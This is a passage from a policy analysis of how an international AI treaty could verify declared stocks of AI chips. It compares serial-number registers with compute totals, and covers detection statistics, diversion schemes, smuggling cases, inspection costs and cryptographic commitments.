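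That many H100s could complete the prohibited run in two days. If the state diverted only 1,000, it would set off the alarm 13% of the time, compared with 5% if it had diverted nothing. To detect a loss of 1,000 reliably, the inspectorate would need a standard error of 0.34%, about what the IAEA expects at a uranium fuel plant. Running the test 35 times could achieve this if the errors were independent. But if the error came from a wrong assumption about the site's efficiency, it would recur in every test, and repetition wouldn't reduce it.

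### The argument over nuclear bulk plants

Critics of nuclear safeguards have made a similar calculation about plants that separate plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites an estimate for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which was then starting up. With a 1% measurement error and one physical inventory a year, the plant would have to lose 246 kilograms of plutonium before inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting the loss. The IAEA's threshold for a possible bomb is 8 kilograms. A state could therefore remove plutonium gradually, in amounts that fell within the measurement error.

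Lyman also shows that a discrepancy can last for years when nobody can establish its cause. By 1994, a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, had a MUF of about 69 kilograms. The operator believed that the plutonium was stuck to the equipment, but its instruments could measure such residue only to within about 15%. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the residue directly, but the operator refused. After an advocacy group made the MUF public, the operator gave in and spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

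According to Kuperman and colleagues, the IAEA replies that it doesn't rely on accounting alone but also puts seals on tanks and cameras in sensitive areas. An agreement called the Additional Protocol gives it wider access to look for undeclared plants. If it concludes that a state has none, it can relax its inspections of declared plants, because the state would have nowhere to turn diverted material into a weapon. Kuperman and colleagues object that the IAEA would have to be very confident that it could find every undeclared plant, and that a state could send the material to another country.

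The critics' argument applies only partly to chips. Measurement error at a plutonium plant grows with the amount of material that flows through it, whereas a test run measures everything in the building. If a state removed 1,000 chips every quarter, the gap would reach 4,000 after a year, and at least one of the four tests would have an 87% chance of setting off the alarm, assuming independent errors. Slow diversion would therefore be detected eventually, but the first 1,000 chips could have finished a prohibited run months earlier.

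The IAEA's argument about undeclared plants is also weaker for chips, because a diverted H100 needs only electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. A data centre with a thousand chips would be far below that size.

Seals should work better at a data centre than at a plutonium plant, where Kuperman and colleagues say the many pipes, valves and pumps make it impossible to seal or film everything. The example site has 12,500 nearly identical servers. If inspectors sealed each one, and technicians broke a seal only to replace a chip, about nine in ten seals would still be intact after 90 days. Inspectors could then concentrate on the servers with broken seals, though they would still need to check that the intact seals were genuine. The IAEA checked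 about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. Seals would be particularly useful if the site declared total compute, because they would make it much harder to borrow chips for an inspection.

### What a found chip proves

Suppose inspectors find a server with eight H100s in an undeclared warehouse. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows up to 16 H100s outside a declared facility, so the server might be legal.

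With a register, the inspectors can look up the eight chips' serial numbers. If the register lists the chips as installed at the example site, the entries are wrong. The operator might say it removed them after its last report, which could be true for up to 90 days with quarterly reports but only one day with daily reports. If the register lists them as destroyed, somebody signed a false certificate. If it doesn't list them, either someone failed to declare them or they were legally exempt, and the manufacturer's records may show who bought them. In the first two cases, even one chip would justify checking every line of the site's register.

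If operators declared only a compute total, the chips would still have serial numbers, and NVIDIA could probably name the first buyer. But if that buyer was the operator of the example site, it could say that it had replaced these chips long ago and that its declared total was correct, and nothing in its declaration would contradict this. The inspectors would have to recount the chips at the site, and if the operator had installed new chips in place of the old ones, the count would match the declared total.

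If the warehouse held a thousand H100s, it would violate the draft treaty under either system, but the register would make it easier to tell who was responsible. Baker points out that enforcing a treaty with more than two parties requires knowing who broke it. He thinks his system could identify the violator, because it would tie a violation to a particular facility, its owner and its host state. But a thief could also have taken the chips, so he would add security requirements throughout the supply chain to make it harder to steal chips unnoticed. A register can show where a chip was last supposed to be, but investigators would still have to find out who moved it.

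An inspection under either system depends on somebody first finding the warehouse. Baker looked at four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, the IAEA began investigating mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq after the Gulf War, where the UN Security Council had given the IAEA unusually broad powers.

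### Matching declarations with production

Inspectors at declared sites can't find chips that no state ever declared. To look for those, the inspectorate has to compare the declarations with what manufacturers have produced:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips declared − chips known to be destroyed or exempt

Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers such as NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. National authorities would then compare these records with the declared clusters.

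Epoch AI's figures, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, give an idea of how large the initial gap might be. Epoch could not trace 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips in its count, or 22%, to an owning company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch identified the buildings housing only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. It worked from public sources and looked only for large facilities, so governments with access to sales records should do considerably better.

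Inspectors would have less success tracing chips that changed hands several times. Avellar and Grunewald explain that some customers buy directly from NVIDIA, while others buy from server builders or resellers, many of them small companies. They think following the paperwork for every chip would be infeasible, and they rate document checks as having low effectiveness because sellers can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. Some old chips will have no paper trail at all. If owners had scrapped 1% of the 20.2 million chips without keeping records, 202,000 would be innocently missing from the accounts, two hundred times the number needed for a quick prohibited run.

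With registers, the inspectorate could match the manufacturers' serial numbers with those that states declared. For each chip that didn't match, it could question the first buyer. With compute totals, it would have only one number for the whole discrepancy, and mistakes could cancel out. If one state hid 50,000 H100s and another accidentally counted 50,000 twice, the world total would still be correct.

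Inspectors should be able to account for chips made after the agreement starts much better than for older ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, as Shavit proposed. To check that factories report their full output, Baker suggests installing instruments on the machines, monitoring purchases of materials and watching what leaves the building. The inspectorate could then insist that every new chip be accounted for. The millions of older chips would remain the larger problem until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

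## How diverted chips could be explained as routine changes

When inspectors ask for a chip that isn't in its server, an honest operator might say that it failed, is being repaired, or was sold. A state that has diverted the chip will give one of the same answers. It could also try to avoid the question by borrowing chips from another site or putting the missing chip's label on something else.

Recent smuggling cases give only a limited idea of how people might pass off diverted chips as routine changes. US export rules rarely require an owner to account for a chip after delivery, so smugglers have mostly lied about who was buying the chips and what was in the boxes, and have had little reason to invent failures or repairs. They would have a reason to do so under a treaty that tracked chips for their whole lives.

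### Working chips reported as dead

Suppose 5% of the example site's chips fail each year, but the operator reports 6%. It removes 6,000 chips instead of 5,000, replaces them all, and sends the 1,000 that still work to a secret data centre. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, the extra replacements would cost about $31 million, which a state could easily afford.

The register lists each of the thousand chips as faulty or destroyed, with a replacement beside it, and none of these entries looks wrong. The compute total stays at 98.9 million TFLOP/s because the replacements are the same model. If the operator also reports gross additions and removals, both rise by a fifth.

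An inspectorate would notice this easily if it knew the true failure rate, because with 5,000 expected failures, chance alone would rarely change the yearly count by more than about 140. But it doesn't know the true rate, and other sites are a poor guide to it. Delta replaced only about 0.45% of its chips a year across both generations, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and Meta's two research clusters differed by a factor of about three. If the better cluster had replaced 2% of its chips a year, the other would have replaced 6%, and an inspectorate that compared them might have accused an honest operator of hiding hundreds of chips.

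Comparing a site's failure rate with a general norm can also hide cheating. If the example site's chips were as reliable as Delta's, only about 450 would fail each year, and a treaty that accepted 5% as normal would let the operator divert another 4,550 and report them as failures. Comparing a site with its own past works better, but an operator who plans ahead can exaggerate failures from the first quarter, so that the false ones become part of the site's usual rate. Failure statistics are useful for deciding which site to visit next, but they are weak evidence of whether an operator has diverted chips.

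It would be better to keep every failed chip in the declared inventory until an inspector has watched its destruction. An operator that reported 6,000 failures would then have to produce 6,000 chips. Inspectors wouldn't need to test whether the chips had failed, because destroying a working H100 also prevents its use for training. During these visits, which Baker calls elimination inspections, inspectors would be present while the operator followed a specified procedure. Unattended surveillance equipment would help catch an operator that falsely reported melting chips down.

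The operator could still use chips falsely reported as failed before handing them over. On the assumptions in the MIRI calculation, a prohibited run takes about 11,700 chip-days, or a thousand H100s running for just under twelve days. If inspectors come every 90 days, the number of falsely reported chips at the 6% rate grows from zero to 247 over the quarter. That gives the state about 11,100 chip-days, almost enough for the run. It can then deliver the chips for destruction with its records in order. If a site as reliable as Delta claimed a 5% failure rate, it would gain about 50,000 chip-days a quarter. Technicians should therefore put dead chips into a locked store on the day they remove them, with the inspectorate's camera on the door.

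Substitution is harder to prevent. Inspectors can't read a dead chip's serial number electronically, so the operator could divert a working chip, put its sticker on a dead H100 from the scrap market, and hand over the dead one. To catch this, inspectors would have to remove the heat sink and read the number on the chip itself, at least for a random sample.

Governments could also offer to buy broken chips. This would take broken H100s off the market, where a cheat would look for substitutes for diverted chips, and give private owners a reason not to sell them for parts. It would do little to stop a state that was itself cheating, since the state would be both buyer and seller. An international fund would be a better buyer, and it should have the chips destroyed under the same supervision.

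Baker suggests a compulsory storage period as an alternative to supervised destruction, so that the chips would be unusable or obsolete by the time the operator got rid of them. This doesn't fit well with a fixed limit on training, because an H100 that still works in ten years will be as fast as it is now. With a five-year storage period, the example site would accumulate 25,000 chips, and someone would have to guard them all.

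The destruction rule is less effective when the operator declares total compute instead of serial numbers. The operator would keep dead chips in its declared storage figure until it handed them over, and inspectors could count them. But inspectors couldn't tell whether the chips had come from the site's servers, so the operator could hand over any dead H100 in place of one it had diverted.

### Chips that never come back from repair

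If the example site sent all its failed chips to a repairer and each was away for 90 days, about 1,233 would be away at any time. If the repairs took only two weeks, about 190 of those chips would be under repair, and the other thousand or so could have been diverted.

If the operator declares only total compute, it could report 1,233 chips under repair every quarter, and nobody could tell whether they were different chips each time or the same ones for years. A serial-number register shows which, because each entry has a date. If chip 0417 has been at the repairer since 20 February and is still there in November, the inspectorate can ask about it.

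A time limit, such as the 90 days suggested earlier for the weekly repair scheme, isn't enough by itself, since 130 H100s can finish a prohibited run in 90 days. The treaty also needs a much shorter limit for transport. Baker would limit how long chips can be in transit, and he suggests filming them on the way and fitting the vehicles with GPS devices. If the repairer had to confirm each chip's arrival within seven days, about 96 of the site's chips would be on their way to the repairer at any time. A week's use of 96 chips is under 700 chip-days. In theory, the state could route every weekly shipment through a secret data centre, but it would have to install and remove 96 chips a week for four months to complete one run.

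Once the repairer has confirmed receipt, inspectors need to check that the chips are there, in case the repairer is part of the scheme. Finding diverted chips among the repairs takes few checks because the repair list is much shorter than the site's full register. If 130 of the 1,233 chips on the list were missing, 21 random checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Finding one of 130 missing chips in the full register with the same probability would take 1,771 checks.

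Inspectors could also ask the owner to send in randomly chosen chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby embassy, consulate or trade office, which is too little time to bring chips back from another country. If a repairer has taken a requested chip apart, the repairer could send the pieces.

Genuine repairs will sometimes miss the 90-day deadline because the operator depends on an outside company. The inspectorate should grant an extension only after someone has seen the chip. Without an extension, the chip would count toward the site's unexplained difference, and an operator with too many overdue chips would lose its standing approval for repair shipments.

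### Sales to buyers who disappear

Smugglers already use resale to hide where chips have gone. Erich Grunewald described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the company vanishes. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

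The alleged diversion in the Super Micro case followed a similar pattern and involved billions of dollars' worth of servers, according to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports that a pass-through company in Southeast Asia placed the orders and that its executives helped give the manufacturer false documents. The servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to other countries in the region, where workers put them in unmarked boxes to be sent to China, according to *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026).

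Prosecutors say that servers worth more than half a billion dollars went to China between April and mid-May 2025. That much money would buy about 16,000 H100s at the price above, but prosecutors didn't name the chips, and the servers contained other parts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that one of the accused, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty and that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges.

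In a separate investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, the false records were shipping papers. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas) reports that US authorities seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs and that a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* describes one shipment in November 2024. The Fort Bend man inspected the chips in person, then sent paperwork that called them "Computer Servers". The chips went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong without the required licence. Prosecutors also mentioned "adapter modules" and "adapter cards" as false descriptions, according to KEDT (2025).

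A treaty could require the buyer and seller to report every sale, and count the chips as the seller's until the two reports match. The seller would list the identifiers of the chips it shipped, and the buyer would list those that arrived at a declared site. If the example site sold 5,000 chips and the buyer confirmed only 4,600, the seller would still have to account for the other 400. False descriptions on customs forms would matter less, because the inspectorate would compare identifiers instead.

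The matching rule would be stricter than US export law. Avellar and Grunewald explain that NVIDIA and server builders must ask questions when they see warning signs, but are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller plans to divert the chips. Under the matching rule, a seller would have a reason to avoid buyers who might not file a report.

Matching alone would probably have missed the Super Micro scheme, because the buyer was allegedly involved and its report would have agreed with the seller's. People at the seller can be involved too. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of AI servers to China. They include an NVIDIA senior manager and two Super Micro employees, and they allegedly helped to forge documents, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme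 Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

Records from outside the sale make collusion harder. Avellar and Grunewald would compare the licence with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the document that travels with the cargo) and the warehouse's log of what arrived. But conspirators who control the paperwork can make all these records match, so an inspector needs to see the chips soon after delivery. A minimum holding period like the one Baker suggests, perhaps 30 days, would keep the chips in one place long enough for that visit.

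The authorities can do much less once the chips are gone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and six other companies to its Entity List of restricted firms. Megaspeed had faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, and Commerce had handed its investigation to the Justice Department about a year earlier. A listing can stop a company's future purchases, but it doesn't locate chips it has already received.

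US licences for selling H200s to China require licensees to identify downstream users and restrict resale and re-export. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, think these conditions will be hard to audit once the chips are in China. A treaty should make auditing easier, because China would be a party to it and would have agreed to inspections.

If chips were declared by total compute, the inspectorate could compare only the amounts that the seller and buyer reported, so a delivery of other chips could replace the missing ones.

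### One set of chips at two sites

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips at each of two sites, but has diverted 1,000 from Site B. If inspectors count Site A on Monday and Site B on Thursday, the operator can truck 125 eight-chip servers from A to B between the two counts, and both totals will appear correct.

Under a register, the borrowed chips' serial numbers don't match those of the diverted chips, and changing the entries doesn't help. If the operator lists the borrowed chips at both sites, the inspectorate can find a thousand duplicate entries in its database without visiting either site. If the operator reports moving them from one site to the other, the diverted chips will still be listed but missing. The operator can only avoid this by putting false serial numbers on the borrowed chips.

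If a declaration gives only total compute, inspectors must either count the chips at all sites simultaneously or freeze chip movement until they finish. The freeze can be short. If inspectors open 230 randomly chosen servers and spend a minute on each, they can finish a site in about four hours. Ten teams, each inspecting one site a day, could cover 50 sites in five days. About 70 chips would fail at each site in that time, and technicians could replace them with spares already in the building. A single team would need 50 days, during which about 685 chips would fail at each site.

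Someone also has to make sure that no chips move during the freeze. Baker suggests checking whatever leaves a data centre during an inspection. That would work, but a freeze would require people or cameras at the exits of all 50 sites. Two friendly states could also lend each other chips, so the freeze would have to cover both. Declaring serial numbers would avoid all this, which is a strong reason to do it, even for a state that would prefer to declare only a total.

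### Copied and altered identifiers

A register can't detect diversion if inspectors accept labels that anyone can move. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras recorded workers using hair dryers to move labels and serial-number stickers to non-working dummy servers. Prosecutors say there were thousands of these dummies, as Singh and colleagues report.

Scannell reports that, according to the indictment, one of the manufacturer's auditors was "off-site enjoying entertainment" paid for by the pass-through company, and Sun took photographs and videos of the dummies for him. The audit therefore relied on stickers that the suspects had moved and pictures that one of them had taken. Checking more servers in the same way wouldn't have helped. The usual 230 random checks give a 90% chance of detecting a thousand missing chips only if inspectors recognise every fake. If they recognised one fake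 in ten, the chance would fall to about 21%.

A serial number engraved on the chip couldn't be removed with a hair dryer, but people can engrave false numbers too. Cryptographic identity is a stronger option. Avellar and Grunewald explain that each modern AI chip contains a unique secret key, which it can use to prove its identity in a process called attestation. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer. The number is new each time, so replaying an earlier answer doesn't work. A dummy chip with a perfect sticker can't answer because it has no key.

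Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number and confirming with attestation, because attestation takes more time and resources. For a treaty, it would make sense to use attestation on every working chip in the random sample. Each server holds eight chips, so inspectors could check several at once.

A chip has to be switched on to respond to an attestation request, so attestation can't check dead chips, spares in boxes or chips on a truck. A state would hide diverted chips in these categories. Inspectors still need to read the physical serial numbers on such chips, or insist on switching the spares on. Koopmanschap and Barten note that older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security, and they leave open whether external devices could cover all of them.

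A correct answer also doesn't prove that the chip is in front of the inspector. A dummy could relay the question over a hidden connection to the real chip in another building and send back that chip's answer. Inspectors can guard against this by unplugging the server from the network before they ask, or by timing the reply.

The states must also trust whoever holds the keys. If a government ordered its chip maker to put the same key in two chips, both would pass the test. The inspectorate would notice if it tested both chips at the same time, but not if one stayed in a secret data centre with no outside connection. The United States would worry about this with Huawei's chips and China with NVIDIA's, so inspectors from the other side would have to watch the factories install the keys. An attacker might also extract a key from a chip and copy it, but doing this to a thousand chips would take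 far more work than moving a thousand stickers.

A compute total has no serial numbers to forge, but a dummy chip can still fool an inspector who is counting H100s. Inspectors would detect a dummy if they made the chips in its server perform a calculation, but if they tested the whole site at once, a thousand dummies would fall within the measurement error.

### Chip-location proposals in the United States

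The United States is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a corresponding bill in the House. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version that would also make manufacturers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

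By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The choice matters because inventory monitoring could be close to a serial register, while location tracking might only estimate where a running chip is.

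An industry group that includes NVIDIA earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. NVIDIA has since announced it will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify chips' identities and locations for US government inspections. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has not disclosed how it will enforce either measure.

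Location checks would be most useful against false resale. If a company in Malaysia claims to own a chip that responds from China, the check would reveal the chip's location regardless of its stickers and sales documents. But Tang and Tran report that current prototypes are accurate only to within a few hundred miles, and they recommend using them to choose which chips to investigate.

Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to deceive such a system. An operator could slow its replies by sending them along a longer route, use fast private fibre to make a chip appear to be somewhere else, or take over one of the servers that measure the delay. NVIDIA's system also relies on NVIDIA's own servers, which China would be unlikely to accept as neutral in a treaty.

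Location checks are weakest against diverted chips that appear to have failed. Tang and Tran suggest paying attention to chips that "go dark", but at the example site about 14 chips a day would fail and go dark, and hundreds more would be out of service at any moment. A diverted chip that stays offline looks the same as a dead one. With a register, the inspectorate could at least compare the silent chips with those the operator had reported as faulty, spare or under repair. It should also keep checking for replies from chips reported as destroyed, since a single reply would prove the report false.

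### Several explanations at once

A careful state would use several explanations. It could report 250 extra failures, leave 250 chips at a repairer, sell 250 to a company that soon closes and hide the last 250 behind copied labels. Each number might look like ordinary disorder, but together they make up the thousand chips needed for a quick prohibited run. The inspectorate should therefore set one limit on the total number of chips that an operator has accounted for but no independent party has seen. It can calculate that total from a register, using the status and date on each line. With only a compute total, it would need separate counts of removed, stored and repaired chips, and even then it couldn't tell whether the same chips had been missing all along.

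| False explanation | What a serial register shows | What a compute total shows | Rule that closes most of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips are dead or scrapped | Named chips with plausible entries | No change; gross removals rise | Chips stay on the books, in a guarded store, until inspectors witness their destruction |
| Chips are away for repair | Which chips are away, and since when | At most, a steady number under repair | Short limit for transport, longer one for repair, spot checks at the repairer |
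| Someone bought the chips | The last seller and the named buyer | A fall in capacity at the seller's site | Seller remains responsible until the buyer's report matches, with an early inspection |
| Chips borrowed from another site belong here | Wrong or duplicate identifiers | The correct total at each site | Register: compare identifiers. Total: simultaneous counts or a freeze on movement |
| A dummy or relabelled chip is the real one | A correct entry, if inspectors trust labels | A correct count, if inspectors don't test the hardware | Attestation for working chips, physical examination for the rest |

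## What each design reveals and costs, and how to combine them

A serial register exposes more false explanations than a compute total, but it also reveals more to the other party. Governments and companies would have reasons to object, some of them good.

### What the other party learns

If the example site declared only a compute total, the inspectorate would learn where the site is, how much capacity it has and how fast that capacity is growing. Counts by type would also show which chips it uses. A serial register would add every chip's identity and history. After a few quarters of updates to the register, the inspectorate could work out the site's failure rate, who repairs its chips and who its customers are. If it also had the manufacturers' sales records, it could work out who first bought each chip and when.

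The sales records would be awkward for China because smugglers have supplied some of its NVIDIA chips, and a register would help US prosecutors trace them. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips bought before it began.

Armed forces would worry more about location. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the information inspectors need to check compliance could also be used by an enemy. A military that sees its chips as crucial to its power won't want the other side to know where they all are. Even in peacetime, the locations would help someone planning a cyberattack. The MIRI draft gives this worry some basis, since Scher and colleagues say one advantage of concentrating chips in declared facilities is that others can disable them more easily if a state breaks the agreement.

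Declaring total compute doesn't avoid this problem, because the state must still name the site each total describes. A single national figure would hide the locations, but inspectors wouldn't know where to go. A total can also embarrass a government. Harack and colleagues mention that verification might expose a state that is bluffing about its power, and a low compute figure would do that very clearly.

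The seriousness of the tradeoff depends, in their account, on how sensitive the information is, how much inspectors learn beyond what they need, and what the other side already knows from its own intelligence. Satellites can already see the example site, so its location is much less sensitive than that of two hundred chips in the basement of an intelligence agency. The precedents are mixed. Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared they would learn about the security apparatus that protected his regime.

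For sensitive sites, Harack and colleagues propose special hardware that would let the other side monitor chips closely without being able to locate them accurately. That might work for monitoring what chips do, but inspectors need to know where a building is to open the servers inside it. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. It would be simpler for a military to move most of its chips out of sensitive bases and into ordinary data centres before the agreement starts.

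The choice of declaration most affects how much inspectors learn beyond what they need. To look for a thousand missing chips at the example site, they need about 230 identifiers per visit, but a full register gives them 100,000.

### What the inspections would cost

Record-keeping shouldn't decide which design to use. The register takes up to 1,000 hours of staff time a year, while a total with gross changes by type needs perhaps a few dozen entries. Either is trivial for a site whose chips cost about $3.1 billion at the price used earlier.

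The number of items to inspect is also similar. To have a 90% chance of noticing that 130 chips are missing, inspectors need to make 1,771 checks per visit under a register. Under a total, they would have to open about 1,700 servers to find one of the 17 that the operator had emptied or partly emptied. The time this takes depends on how closely they look. At a minute per server, 1,700 servers take 28 hours. The earlier estimate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year allows nearly two hours per chip, enough to remove and examine it. Inspectors who only count chips will be faster, but they will count dummies as real chips.

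Inspectors' salaries are affordable. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year. Eight such inspectors would cost the example site about $1 million, or 0.03% of the price of its chips. According to the paper, AI inspectors could earn far more in industry, where senior engineers may make $500,000 to $3 million. That is a problem when inspectors have to judge AI models, but less so when they only check chips, because a good data-centre technician can identify an H100.

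Baker roughly estimated that inspectors worldwide would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. For comparison, he estimated that IAEA inspectors check 25,000 seals and about 140,000 other items a year. He concluded that, relative to the size of the world economy, the burden would be either lower than the IAEA's or less than ten times higher.

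Two of his assumptions look very different today. He assumed 2.5 billion chips, deliberately far more than existed, and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Epoch AI's count is only 20.2 million chips. But the run that the MIRI draft prohibits takes about 11,700 chip-days, whereas 10,000 chips produce 3.65 million chip-days in a year. His formula gives these results:

| Chips in the world | Missing chips to detect | Rounds a year | Checks a year |
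|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 58,000 to 580,000 |
| 20.2 million | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 460 to 4,650 |
| 20.2 million | 130 | 4 | 1.43 million |
| 20.2 million | 13,000 | 4 | 14,300 |

The third row is the MIRI draft, with inspections every 90 days. It comes to nearly nine times Baker's figure for the IAEA and would take about 1,430 inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has around 100, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. In the last row, the treaty prohibits training only above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit, and about 15 inspectors could do the work. The training limit affects the number of inspectors needed far more than the choice between serial numbers and totals does.

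Inspections also interrupt computing. Baker assumed that each check would put 100 chips out of use for a day, and estimated a loss of 0.006% of world output. The loss is small because he assumed that a violation would require 10,000 chips for a year, so inspectors would need to check only 0.023% of all chips annually. The example site, where inspectors would look for 130 missing chips four times a year, would lose 1.9% of the year's computing if each check caused the same interruption. If each check stopped only one eight-chip server for an hour, the loss would be about 300 times smaller.

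When one server stops during a training run on 16,000 chips, the whole run stops, and a nine-minute stop wastes 100 chip-days. The operator can avoid most of this loss by first moving that server's work to a spare, so inspectors should allow a few minutes for the move while keeping the chosen server in view. They could also check many servers during one pause. Testing the site's total speed would be more disruptive because every chip has to take part. One hour of testing each quarter would use about 16,700 chip-days a year, compared with 2,400 for stopping each sampled server for an hour.

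In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification equipment only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Those limits are for a more ambitious system that checks what the chips are computing. Inspections to count and identify chips are cheap by that standard, unless each one halts a large training run.

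### Tonnage and named ships

A treaty can use totals and individual identities together, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did. The official text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (HM Stationery Office, 1924), limited each navy's total tonnage of replacement capital ships (the largest warships) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also named the 70 ships that the five powers could keep, with the tonnage of each.

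The replacement rules connected the two. A navy could generally replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion. It had to tell the other powers which ship it was replacing, when it laid the new keel, and how large the new ship would be. It had to start disabling the old ship by the time the new one was complete, finish within six months, and scrap it within 18 months. If a ship sank in an accident, the navy could replace it immediately, within the tonnage limit. Navies could also refit old ships with better protection against aircraft and submarines, but could add no more than 3,000 tons to each.

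The naval rules would deal with the upgrade that defeats a compute total, in which 2,000 B200s replace 4,550 H100s. The owner would have to name the old chips and destroy them on a schedule. The treaty also prohibited giving or selling a warship to a foreign navy, so the old ships couldn't reappear in another country's fleet.

Secrecy was less of a problem for the naval treaties around 1922, because everyone knew the battleships' names and seventy battleships are hard to hide. Harack and colleagues cite these treaties as a case where states could see enough with their own means of monitoring. A treaty that applies the same rules to 100,000 chips in a closed building needs a way to commit each state to its list of chips without publishing the list.

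### Committing to a list without showing it

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single character changes the code completely. Nobody can feasibly work back from a code to the text or find two texts that share a code. A state can therefore make a cryptographic commitment to its register by sending the inspectorate the code and keeping the register itself. If the state later changes a line, the register will no longer match the code.

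*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten) describes such a scheme for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites, which North Korea feared would serve as a target list. North Korea would commit to the full list at the start and reveal it site by site as talks progressed. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had already suggested something similar for warheads, because most states are reluctant to declare how many they have.

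If the state hashed the whole register at once, it would have to reveal every line to prove anything about one of them. Philippe and colleagues avoid this with a Merkle tree. The state hashes each line separately, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single top code remains. To prove the contents of line 4 in a four-line register, the state shows line 4, the code for line 3, and the joint code for lines 1 and 2. The inspectorate calculates the top code from these and checks that it matches the top code the state sent earlier. The inspectorate learns nothing about the other three lines. For a register of 100,000 lines, the state has to supply only 17 codes along with the line.

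Each line also needs a secret random number. Serial numbers are easy to guess, and an inspectorate with the manufacturers' lists could otherwise hash every known one and see which codes matched. Philippe and colleagues add a second random number, supplied by the inspectors, to prove that the state made the commitment after receiving it.

A combined declaration for AI chips could work like this:

1. The state declares each site's compute total and its number of chips of each type, with separate figures for servers and storage. It also reports gross additions and removals.
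2. The operator keeps the serial register. Every evening, the state signs the top code and sends it to the inspectorate. Each code also covers the previous one, which ties the state to its whole history of declarations.
3. When chips leave for repair, sale or destruction, the state opens their lines and names the recipient.
4. During an inspection, a random number picks lines from the previous evening's register. The state opens those lines and shows the chips.
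5. Inspectors also count the chips in randomly chosen servers, without recording identifiers, and compare the result with the declared counts.

Neither side should be able to influence the random number. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests using public random number generators for a similar purpose, choosing which missile silos a state should show to be empty.

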